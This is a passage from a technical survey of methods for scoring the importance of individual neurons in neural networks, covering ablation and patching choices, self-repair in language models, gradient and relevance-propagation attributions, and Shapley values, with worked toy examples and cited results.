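Later layers still need a value in place of the removed neuron's activation, and the choice of value affects the importance score. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information that the network was using, and only this effect reflects the neuron's importance. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or contradicts what other components carry. A contradiction can push later activations into states that never occurred in training.

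| Replacement | What the score measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The loss when the neuron adds nothing to later layers | Zero may be a rare value for this neuron |
| Mean activation | The loss when the neuron is stuck at its average | The neuron may never take its average value |
| Activation plus random noise | Sensitivity to disturbance | Some of the original signal remains, and strong noise gives extreme values |
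| Activation on a random other input (resampling) | The loss when the neuron carries information about the wrong input | The value is normal but may contradict other neurons, and results vary from draw to draw |
| Activation on a matched input | The neuron's part in the difference between two inputs | Neurons that handle what the inputs share score 0 |
| Best constant | The smallest possible loss when the neuron carries no information | Someone has to find the constant for each component |

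The same neuron can get very different scores from different ablation methods. Suppose a neuron z is 0 on three quarters of inputs and 4 on the rest, and the output is min(1, z). Mean ablation sets z to 1, which gives the same output as 4, so the network behaves as if z were always on. The average squared error in the output is 3/4 with mean ablation, 3/8 with resampling, 1/4 with zero ablation, and 3/16 with the best constant (z = 1/4). The neuron's score is therefore four times as high with mean ablation as with the best constant.

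Experiments have not shown which simple replacement value is best. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found the mean clearly more damaging than zero in convolutional networks. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced a random half of the attention neurons in four transformers. Attention neurons are the numbers that attention heads compute just before their final projection into the residual stream. In the language model Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 49.7% with the mean, 48.0% with zero and 51.3% with each neuron's most common value. It fell to between 18% and 27% with activations from random inputs. Those inputs were random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, so resampling from ordinary sentences might do less harm. In an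 image model, the differences between the mean, zero and the most common value were not statistically significant.

Pochinkov and colleagues also plotted how often neurons take each value. Most neurons' values centre on zero, which explains why replacing them with zero or with their mean often gives similar results. A minority do not centre on zero, and some have two peaks, neither at zero.

### Optimal ablation

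Li and Janson start from a definition of importance: how much worse does the model do, at best, if a component may carry no information about the input? Let M(X) be the model's output on input X, and let M_A(X, a) be its output when component A has the fixed value a. L is a loss that measures how far one output is from another, and E is the average over inputs from the task. Optimal ablation uses the constant

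a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

and the component's importance is

Δ_opt = E[L(M_A(X, a*), M(X))] − E[L(M(X), M(X))]

The second term is the loss of the intact model measured against itself, and it is the same for every ablation.

No replacement that is independent of the input can give a Δ smaller than Δ_opt. Let g(a) be the expected loss when the replacement is the constant a. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, so their loss is g at that value. Resampling draws a value at random, so its loss is an average of g over the values drawn. None of these losses can be lower than the minimum, g(a*). Any amount by which another such method's Δ exceeds Δ_opt must come from spoofing, since a* also contains no information about the input.

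There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. *MIB* trains a* for up to 1,000 steps per component, minimizing the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task rather than the distance from the intact model's outputs.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, Δ_opt was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% under resampling and 33.0% under mean ablation. Δ_opt is smaller by definition, but the size of the gap is an empirical result. It implies that between two thirds and nearly nine tenths of the damage in a typical ablation on this task is spoofing.

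Spoofing also changes how the components rank. Li and Janson treat replacement from a matched input as the best of the earlier methods, and they measured how well the other methods reproduce its ranking. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. This is good evidence against zero ablation in GPT-2 small, though it depends on accepting matched inputs as the standard.

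Optimal ablation corrects only scores that are too high. In the four-neuron network, when b is 1, replacing a with any constant of 0 or more leaves the first term at 1, so a's score remains 0, which is too low.

### Patching between matched sentences

Patching with a matched pair identifies only the components that carry the difference between two inputs. The following example uses the Mary-and-John task.

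1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and record the logit of "John" minus that of "Mary".
2. Run it on a partner sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave the apple to", and store all the activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give one component its stored activation from the partner.
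4. The component's score is the drop in the logit difference.

The two sentences match token by token except for the names. A head that handles the grammar or the store has nearly the same activation in both, so replacing it changes little. Replacing the activation of a head that detects the repeated name removes exactly that information. Because most of the sentence stays the same, the new activation is also less likely to conflict with the model's other activations. Li and Janson give this as the main reason for the method's popularity.

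A score of 0 means something different in patching than in ablation, because patching gives a neuron a score of 0 whenever it has the same value on both inputs, even if the output depends on it. For example, if the partner input for the four-neuron network sets c to 0 and leaves the other neurons at 1, patching c lowers y from 2 to 1. Patching d leaves y at 2 because d is 1 on both inputs, although the product depends on d as much as on c.

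Researchers also have to write the partner sentences. Li and Janson point out that this takes ingenuity for each new task and may be impossible for more general behaviours. The patched activation can leak information because the partner sentence was derived from the original.

### The neuron-deletion experiments

Morcos and colleagues ran an influential early test of whether easily interpreted neurons are also the important ones. They used a small multi-layer perceptron trained on the MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They deleted neurons by setting single units or whole feature maps to zero.

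To measure how easy a neuron is to interpret, they used its class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation over all other classes. A neuron active only for cats scores 1, and a neuron equally active for every class scores 0.

Deleting more selective neurons did not consistently raise the test loss more. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so deleting more selective feature maps tended to do less damage, mostly because of a pattern in the early layers. On ImageNet, deleting selective feature maps did no more damage than deleting others. Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded in a plain-language account, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, that neurons selective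 for cats are no more important than neurons whose activity is hard to interpret.

In the same experiments, networks that had memorized randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as neurons were deleted than networks that had learned real labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and CIFAR-10 data, the five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. A single deletion score therefore depends partly on how much the network as a whole relies on individual neurons.

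Later in 2018, Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed the result about overall performance in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but interpreted it differently. They deleted units (feature maps) from networks that recognize objects or places. Deleting one unit that responded to beds lowered accuracy over 365 kinds of place only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Deleting a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points.

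Selectivity predicted the drop in overall accuracy poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it predicted the largest drop in any one class well. With hundreds of classes, the largest drop is partly due to chance. But in the examples that Zhou and colleagues show, the classes that lose accuracy match the pictures that activate the unit, which chance would not produce. The two studies are compatible because they use different metrics, and accuracy averaged over 365 classes changes little when a unit matters for only three of them.

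In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed neurons' selectivity during training. Discouraging selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2% in one network, and in another they could reduce it by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Encouraging it lowered accuracy in every network they tried. So networks can do without highly selective neurons, though an ordinary network may still use the ones it has.

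More recent studies of other kinds of model mostly fit the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that switching off 28 neurons in a language model, about 0.006% of the total, reduced performance on a task by 17.8%. These were the neurons whose impact scores differed most between task examples and random text. Switching off 28 random neurons, or the 28 with the highest average impact, made almost no difference. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that deleting a couple of dozen class-specific neurons in an audio model affected those classes, while deleting random neurons did not.

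*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) gives a counterexample from the reconstruction of images corrupted by speckle, a grainy kind of noise. Restoring the 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle did not improve the reconstruction. A neuron's selectivity is a reason to test it on the inputs it responds to, but does not by itself show that the neuron matters to the output.

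### Networks that compensate for missing parts

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small on a single task, and suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random activations so that the network learns to cope without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

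One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and later layers can change in response. Across 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers.

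After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more to the predicted token's logit, and later MLP blocks that had been lowering that logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the finding to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the gap between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

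Part of this repair comes from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before a language model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Zero ablation can shrink the stream so much that removing a helpful head raises the correct answer's logit.

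Another part comes from neurons that oppose the head in normal operation. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and something appears to have repaired the other 0.7.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such standing opposition is the general explanation, where Rushing and Nanda had doubted that there was a single one. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they moved them by degrees from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value on the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the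 verdict. If a backup switched on only when the signal disappeared, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. For 68 of the 81, the contribution instead followed a sloping line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is a fixed strength of response. γ was negative for 52 of the 68, so their support for the verdict grew steadily as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well.

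The result also explains why ablation methods give different results. Setting a neuron to zero or to its mean corresponds to a different λ on every prompt, so each method removes a different and unknown amount of signal. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions for weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the straight line holds only between λ = −1 and λ = 1. On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line. These findings strongly support standing opposition as a common cause, but they don't yet show that it is the only one.

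Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this kind of opposition in intact models. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly cancels the previous layer's. When they scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down, the cancellation grew or shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing contribution instead. GPT-2 has backup heads but does not show this pattern, so cancellation between neighbouring layers cannot account for all self-repair.

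### From "no effect" to "unused"

A score of 0 means that removing or replacing the neuron did not change this metric on these inputs while the rest of the network was intact. The network may still use the neuron. Another neuron may duplicate it, as with a and b, or a later neuron may normally cancel most of its effect. The neuron may matter for only a few classes, so that its effect disappears in an average, or its replacement value may be close to its normal one. The effect may also be too small to measure. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that removing single weights from large networks changed accuracy by little more than noise.

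McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, the error would be largest for the components that researchers most want to find. Rushing and Nanda are less worried, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest, so most of the important ones still stand out. This argument holds for a shortlist of the strongest heads, but not for borderline cases or exact duplicates.

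A second round of ablation can find some of what the first misses. In the four-neuron network, b scores 0 at first but 1 once a is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this idea to attention heads. It removes a known set and looks for heads whose effect then grows. As a check, it also measures repair by holding each head at its original activation while the known set is missing. The two measures agreed in direction in 11 of 12 test cases, but they could disagree in other networks. Neuron b has the same activation whether or not a is present, so holding it fixed would show no repair even though its score rises. The method also needs a set to start from, and in the small network the scores from removing one neuron at a time give no reason to start with a.

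Even the first round requires running the model on the chosen inputs once for each neuron. If 28 neurons are 0.006% of a language model's neurons, that means about 470,000 runs. Averaging over 15 replacement activations for each neuron, as McGrath and colleagues did for layers, would raise the number to about 7 million. This is one reason why much of the evidence on self-repair concerns whole layers and attention heads, and why researchers often use gradients to approximate the patching scores of all neurons at once.

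## Importance from gradients and relevance propagation

Gradients provide an estimate of every neuron's ablation score from one forward and one backward pass through the network. The estimate is exact when the output changes in proportion to the neuron's activation, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation are designed to correct this error while keeping most of the speed.

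### How one backward pass scores every neuron

The gradient ∂m/∂z is the rate at which the behaviour metric m changes when a neuron's activation z changes very slightly. To get it for every neuron, the network first runs on the input as usual. A backward pass then works from the metric toward the input, one layer at a time. Suppose neuron z feeds neurons u₁, u₂ and so on in the next layer, and the pass has already computed their gradients. The chain rule gives

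∂m/∂z = (∂m/∂u₁ × ∂u₁/∂z) + (∂m/∂u₂ × ∂u₂/∂z) + …

A backward pass computes each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it, so it takes only a few times as much computation as a forward pass, however many neurons there are. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, and every deep-learning library includes it.

A gradient describes a tiny change, while ablation moves the activation all the way to 0. The simplest way to bridge the gap is to assume that m keeps changing at the same rate throughout. The effect of ablation is then

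m(z) − m(0) ≈ z × ∂m/∂z

This score is activation times gradient. In patching, the replacement is the neuron's activation z′ on a matched input, and the same assumption gives

m(z) − m(z′) ≈ (z − z′) × ∂m/∂z

This is attribution patching. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of inputs.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, explain the two factors with a grammatical example. "The keys on the table" takes "are", and "The key on the table" takes "is". The difference z − z′ is large for a neuron that responds differently to "keys" and "key". The gradient is large if the choice of verb depends on that neuron. For many neurons only one factor is large, and a neuron gets a high score only if both are.

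They applied the method to 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. To test the selection with real interventions, they ran the model on a different task and replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from the alternative version of that task's input. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5% when they came from different domains. The selected neurons therefore affect behaviour, and their effect is fairly specific to a domain. But the test replaced the activations of a thousand or more neurons together, so it doesn't check any single neuron's score, and it can't reveal important neurons that the gradients missed.

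### Saturation

When all four neurons in the four-neuron network y = min(1, a + b) + c × d are at 1, the sum a + b is 2. This is above the cap of 1, so a small change in a or b doesn't change y, and both gradients are 0. The gradient for c is d and the gradient for d is c, so both are 1. Activation times gradient therefore gives a and b a score of 0, and c and d a score of 1.

These scores are the same as those from ablating one neuron at a time. While b stays at 1, y doesn't change as a falls from 1 to 0, and while d stays at 1, y falls linearly with c. An estimate that assumes y changes linearly therefore matches ablation exactly, including its mistake about a and b.

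The estimate fails when the output does not change linearly between the neuron's current value and its replacement. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes a network with input x, a neuron z = 2x and output min(1, z). When x is 1, z is 2 and the output is 1. Ablating z would remove the whole output, but the gradient is 0 because the output has saturated, meaning it has stopped rising. The estimate can also be too large. If the output is max(0, z − 1) and z is 1.1, ablation lowers the output by 0.1, while activation times gradient is 1.1.

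Predicted probabilities are a common source of saturation, since a probability of 99.9% can barely rise further. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore measure importance for a class using the class's score before the network converts it to a probability.

### Integrated gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 as a remedy for saturation. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′ that carries little information, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up the gradients along the way. For input feature i, for example one pixel, the score is

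IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with an average over a number of steps, each of which requires a backward pass.

The scores add up to m(x) − m(x′), the total change in the metric, because the metric changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂m/∂xᵢ at each point on the line, and integrating that rate along the line gives the total change. This property is conservation, which attribution papers usually call completeness. Activation times gradient doesn't have it in general.

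If the neurons in the four-neuron network again copy four inputs and the baseline is zero, all four activations equal α at every point on the line.

- The gradient for a is 1 while a + b = 2α is below 1, which is the first half of the line, and 0 after that. The score is 1/2, and b gets the same.
- The gradient for c is d = α, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2. The score is 1/2, and d gets the same.

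| Method | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

With integrated gradients, a and b no longer appear unimportant. But all four neurons get the same score, even though either a or b is enough alone and c and d work only together.

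One might hope to recover the difference by comparing the two gradient scores. A score that rises from 0 to 1/2 could mark a redundant neuron, and one that falls from 1 to 1/2 could mark a neuron that needs a partner. A second network rules this out:

y = min(1/2, a) + min(1/2, b) + c²/2 + d²/2

With all four neurons at 1, the second network has the same output as the first, 2, and the same scores: 0, 0, 1 and 1 from activation times gradient, and 1/2 for each neuron from integrated gradients. But in this network, no neuron's effect depends on another neuron. Ablating any one lowers y by 1/2, and ablating any pair lowers it by 1. Curvature in the output affects both kinds of score, but neither shows whether that curvature comes from one neuron or from two acting together.

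### Conductance

Integrated gradients score inputs. In the example the neurons copied the inputs, but hidden neurons usually don't. Dhamdhere and colleagues carried the method over to hidden neurons by asking how much of the inputs' credit flows through each neuron, a quantity they call conductance. For a hidden neuron z it is

Cond(z) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂m/∂z) × (∂z/∂xᵢ) dα

The first factor inside the integral is the neuron's effect on the metric, and the second is input i's effect on the neuron. A neuron gets a score of 0 if the inputs never change it or if changing it never affects the metric.

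The conductances of the neurons in a layer add up to m(x) − m(x′), provided that all information from the input passes through that layer. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information around each MLP block, so the neurons of one block account for only part of this difference.

The original formula is slow because it needs the effect of every input on every neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their comparison with ablation to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the problem with a short piece of algebra. As α increases, input i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′. By the chain rule, Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂z/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the neuron itself changes, dz/dα. So

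Cond(z) = ∫₀¹ (∂m/∂z) × (dz/dα) dα

Computing it means running the network at a series of points between the baseline and the input, multiplying the neuron's gradient at each point by the change in its activation since the previous point, and summing the products. One backward pass per point covers all the neurons, so the running time grows with the number of points, not the number of inputs.

The experiments don't show a clear advantage for conductance over activation times gradient, which takes less compute. For each of the 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed the ten filters with the highest conductance from an Inception network, one at a time, and compared each filter's conductance with the drop in the class score. They did the same for other scores, using the top filters for each. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for activation times gradient and only 0.07 for raw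 activation. They argue that the test favours activation times gradient because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. That is fair, but these results give no reason to prefer conductance over activation times gradient for predicting the effect of removing one filter.

Conductance did better at finding filters that characterize a whole class. The researchers trained small classifiers to tell five kinds of object apart using only a few filters chosen by each method. With five filters, average accuracy over four such tasks was 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the difference was smaller, at 88% and 84%.

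Shrikumar and colleagues tested the scores on groups of neurons in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They took the 10% of neurons in a layer that had moved furthest from their baseline values, reset them to those values, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. The table gives the average error. DeepLIFT is an older method that passes differences from a baseline backward through the network by fixed rules.

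| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| DeepLIFT | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |

On this network, forty times as much computation did not improve accuracy over a single gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalizing from this result, since a single gradient is still vulnerable to saturation in other networks. Despite its advantage, DeepLIFT also has the drawback that its rules depend on how the network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

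### Newer variants that share the name

Recent papers on language models often use the name "integrated gradients" for hidden-neuron scores that are not conductance. Arora and colleagues distinguish two variants. The one in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* moves the inputs from baseline to final value, as conductance does, but averages the neuron's gradient over the path and multiplies that average by the neuron's total change. The result is accurate only if the neuron changes at a steady rate. Samuel Marks and co-authors introduced the other, which moves the neuron's own activation in a straight line instead of moving the inputs, as if the neuron were itself an input.

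The variants can disagree even in a tiny network. Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1, two neurons compute p = x and q = x², and the output is p × q, which also rises from 0 to 1.

| What moves | Score of p | Score of q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input, as in conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| The input, with gradients averaged first | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Both neurons together, in straight lines | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
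| Each neuron alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Averaging the gradients first breaks conservation, because q rises mostly late, when its gradient is largest. Moving both neurons in straight lines preserves conservation, but takes the network through states that no input produces, such as p = q = 1/2.

In the last row, a single neuron moves while everything else keeps its normal value, so adding up the gradients along the way gives exactly the change from replacing that neuron. In the four-neuron network, moving each neuron alone gives 0, 0, 1 and 1 again, while moving them together gives 1/2 each. Readers therefore need to know what else moved with a neuron to interpret its integrated-gradients score. Moving each neuron alone also requires separate runs for every neuron, which gradients were supposed to avoid. The score also depends on the chosen target. Cao and colleagues, for example, use integrated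 gradients to score neurons by their effect on another neuron instead of the output.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Sebastian Bach and co-authors introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015. It starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on back to the input. In the basic rule, each neuron receives credit in proportion to what it contributed. If neuron j has activation zⱼ and feeds neuron k with weight wⱼₖ, its relevance is

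Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ × (zⱼ wⱼₖ) / (Σᵢ zᵢ wᵢₖ)

If a neuron with relevance 2 adds up contributions of 3 and 1 from two earlier neurons, those neurons receive relevance of 1.5 and 0.5. The shares always add up to the relevance being divided, so conservation holds by construction. However, when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the sum in the denominator is close to 0 and the shares become very large, so practical versions modify the rule.

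### RelP

RelP adapts relevance propagation to transformers. Jafari and co-authors published it in 2025. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. RelP changes only the backward pass, where it treats parts of the network as constants. In Llama-type models, these parts occur in three operations.

| Operation | Formula | What RelP freezes |
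|---|---|---|
| Normalization | xᵢ / √(ε + mean of x²) | The divisor |
| SiLU, the nonlinear function in the MLP blocks | x × σ(x) | The factor σ(x) |
| Attention | Σₖ Aₖ × vₖ | The attention weights Aₖ, which set how much the head takes from each token |

With these parts frozen, each operation only adds up its inputs with constant weights. For a linear function f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the gradient with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, so the products of inputs and gradients add up to exactly f(x). In a chain of such functions, this property holds at every layer from the output back to the first.

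The MLP blocks need one more rule. In these models a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, g and u, with SiLU applied to g. Once σ(g) is frozen at a constant s, the activation is h = s × g × u. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives

g × (s × u) + u × (s × g) = 2h

The total is twice what it should be, and the credit would double again at every MLP block on the way back. RelP therefore applies the half rule, which divides the gradient by 2 at each such product so that the scores add up to the output again. Arora and colleagues prove this conservation for scores of the form activation times gradient. They also use a version for matched inputs that replaces the activation with the difference in activation. Conservation can fail in that version because the frozen values come from only one of the two inputs.

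In the four-neuron network, the half rule cuts the scores of c and d from 1 to 1/2 each. RelP has no rule for min(1, a + b), but one can treat it like SiLU and write it as (a + b) times a constant, which is 1/2 when a + b is 2. Neurons a and b then also get 1/2 each. One backward pass thus gives the same four scores as integrated gradients, and it also fails to distinguish the redundant pair from the joint one.

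Freezing also removes some real effects from the scores. If a neuron matters only because it changes which token a later attention head reads from, ablating it changes the output, but RelP gives it a score of 0. RelP also holds the divisor in normalization fixed, so it leaves out the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda traced to that divisor.

On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP nevertheless selected neurons better than integrated gradients over activations. Circuits of about 200 MLP neurons came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness, and RelP used one backward pass where integrated gradients used ten. Arora and colleagues also used RelP to compare neurons with learned features. Conservation makes each score a share of the total, so in a later experiment they could keep every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the metric. This left 257 neurons for one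 question about a state capital.

RelP's advantage disappeared on *MIB*, where the components are coarser (attention heads and MLP blocks) and the methods score the connections between them. One of its measures is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better. For Llama 3.1, RelP tied for the best result, 0.08, with plain attribution patching, which uses a single unmodified gradient. Integrated gradients averaged 0.10 with interpolated inputs and 0.16 with interpolated activations, and a random ranking averaged 0.74.

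### Single gradients against integrated gradients for neurons

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of gradient at both levels in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their software library, CircuitKIT, can score either whole heads and MLP blocks, or individual MLP neurons and the individual numbers in each head's output. They ran both methods on Llama 3.2 1B with the Mary-and-John task, keeping the top 70% of components as the circuit each time. They tested each circuit by replacing everything outside it with either activations from a matched input or zeros. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on the matched input.

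| Components | Gradient | Faithfulness, matched input | Faithfulness, zeros | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Single | 0.893 | −0.350 | 77 s |
| Neurons | Integrated | 1.000 | 0.241 | 147 s |
| Heads and blocks | Single | 0.958 | 0.215 | 82 s |
| Heads and blocks | Integrated | 1.000 | 0.346 | 140 s |

Integration helped at both levels, but much more for neurons. The neuron circuit found with single gradients favoured the wrong name when everything outside it was set to zero, with a logit difference of −0.57 compared with 1.69 for the intact model. Seth and colleagues conclude that single gradients are noisiest at fine granularity and that integration matters most there.

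The evidence for that conclusion is thin. It comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and the circuit is barely selective, since it keeps 825,754 of 1,179,648 units. Other results in the same paper favor single gradients. For heads and blocks in GPT-2 small, faithfulness with zeros was 0.883 for single gradients and 0.698 for integrated ones. When Seth and colleagues used the scores to remove 30% of a larger Llama model, the version pruned with single gradients kept 87% of its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions, compared with 57% for integrated gradients. The version pruned with integrated gradients was better at predicting ordinary text, though. Integration reduces one source of error, but it does not produce a better ranking for every purpose.

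### An impossibility theorem

In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what scores like integrated gradients can reveal. Under four main assumptions, these scores are, in the worst case, no better than random guessing for inferring how a model would respond if one input feature changed near its present value.

1. The scores satisfy conservation.
2. The method is linear, so the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores.
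3. The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that bend freely near the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
4. The person has only the scores and can't run the model again.

The core of the argument can be shown with one neuron, whose value z rises from a baseline of 0 to its present value of 1. Three possible outputs are min(1, 2z), z² and 3z − 2z². All three equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at present, so conservation forces a score of 1 in every case. But if z increases slightly from 1, the first output stays the same, the second rises and the third falls, so the score doesn't indicate which will happen. Linearity extends the problem to models that add up the effects of many features.

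The theorem is about input features, but it applies to hidden neurons if one treats a layer's neurons as the inputs to the rest of the network. It rules out any general guarantee that a conserving, linear score predicts the response to a local change, but it doesn't show that such scores mislead in every trained network. These scores can still give the correct effect of ablation, as in the one-neuron example, where the score of 1 is exactly the effect of setting z to 0. Activation times gradient falls outside the theorem because it doesn't satisfy conservation. It correctly gives the response to a tiny change but can give the wrong effect for ablation.

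Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, reply that the theorem doesn't apply to a score trained for the task. Their method learns an ordering of components by gradient descent on a loss that the researcher chooses, such as the drop in performance when only the top-ranked components remain intact. They argue that only the order of the scores matters, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing and conservation doesn't apply. More importantly, they note that Bilodeau and colleagues had themselves called for "a method that directly optimizes the task".

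The first point is weak by itself, because integrated gradients scores can also be turned into an ordering, which adds no information to the scores. The second point is much stronger. Training runs the model repeatedly under the interventions of interest, which the theorem's fourth assumption excludes, so the theorem's proof that a method can fail does not apply. That does not prove that training succeeds, however. Training may settle on a poor ordering, and even a good one is good only for the objective in the loss. A different metric or replacement value requires retraining.

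## Shapley values and interaction scores for neurons

Ablation and gradient scores can mislead when a neuron's effect depends on which other neurons are present. Shapley values address this by averaging a neuron's effect over many partly ablated versions of the network. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the reward of a cooperative game among its players. A neuron's Shapley value depends on its interactions with other neurons but doesn't show what those interactions are, so researchers also compute separate interaction scores.

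### Neurons as players

Ghorbani and Zou treat the neurons of a trained network as players and the behaviour metric as the payoff. For any set S of neurons, v(S) is the metric when only the neurons in S are intact. They fix every other neuron at its mean activation and don't retrain the network, because even light retraining for each set would take too much computation. The metric can be overall accuracy, accuracy on one class, or any other measure of the network's performance, and it doesn't need to be differentiable.

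In a network of n neurons, the Shapley value of neuron i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The formula averages the gain from adding i to sets of each size, then averages over the sizes. Equivalently, if every neuron starts ablated and the neurons are restored one at a time in a random order, φᵢ is the average rise in the metric when i is restored, taken over all orderings.

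The formula is the only one with all of the following properties:

- The values add up to v(all neurons) − v(no neurons), which is conservation.
- A neuron that never changes the metric, whichever others are present, gets 0.
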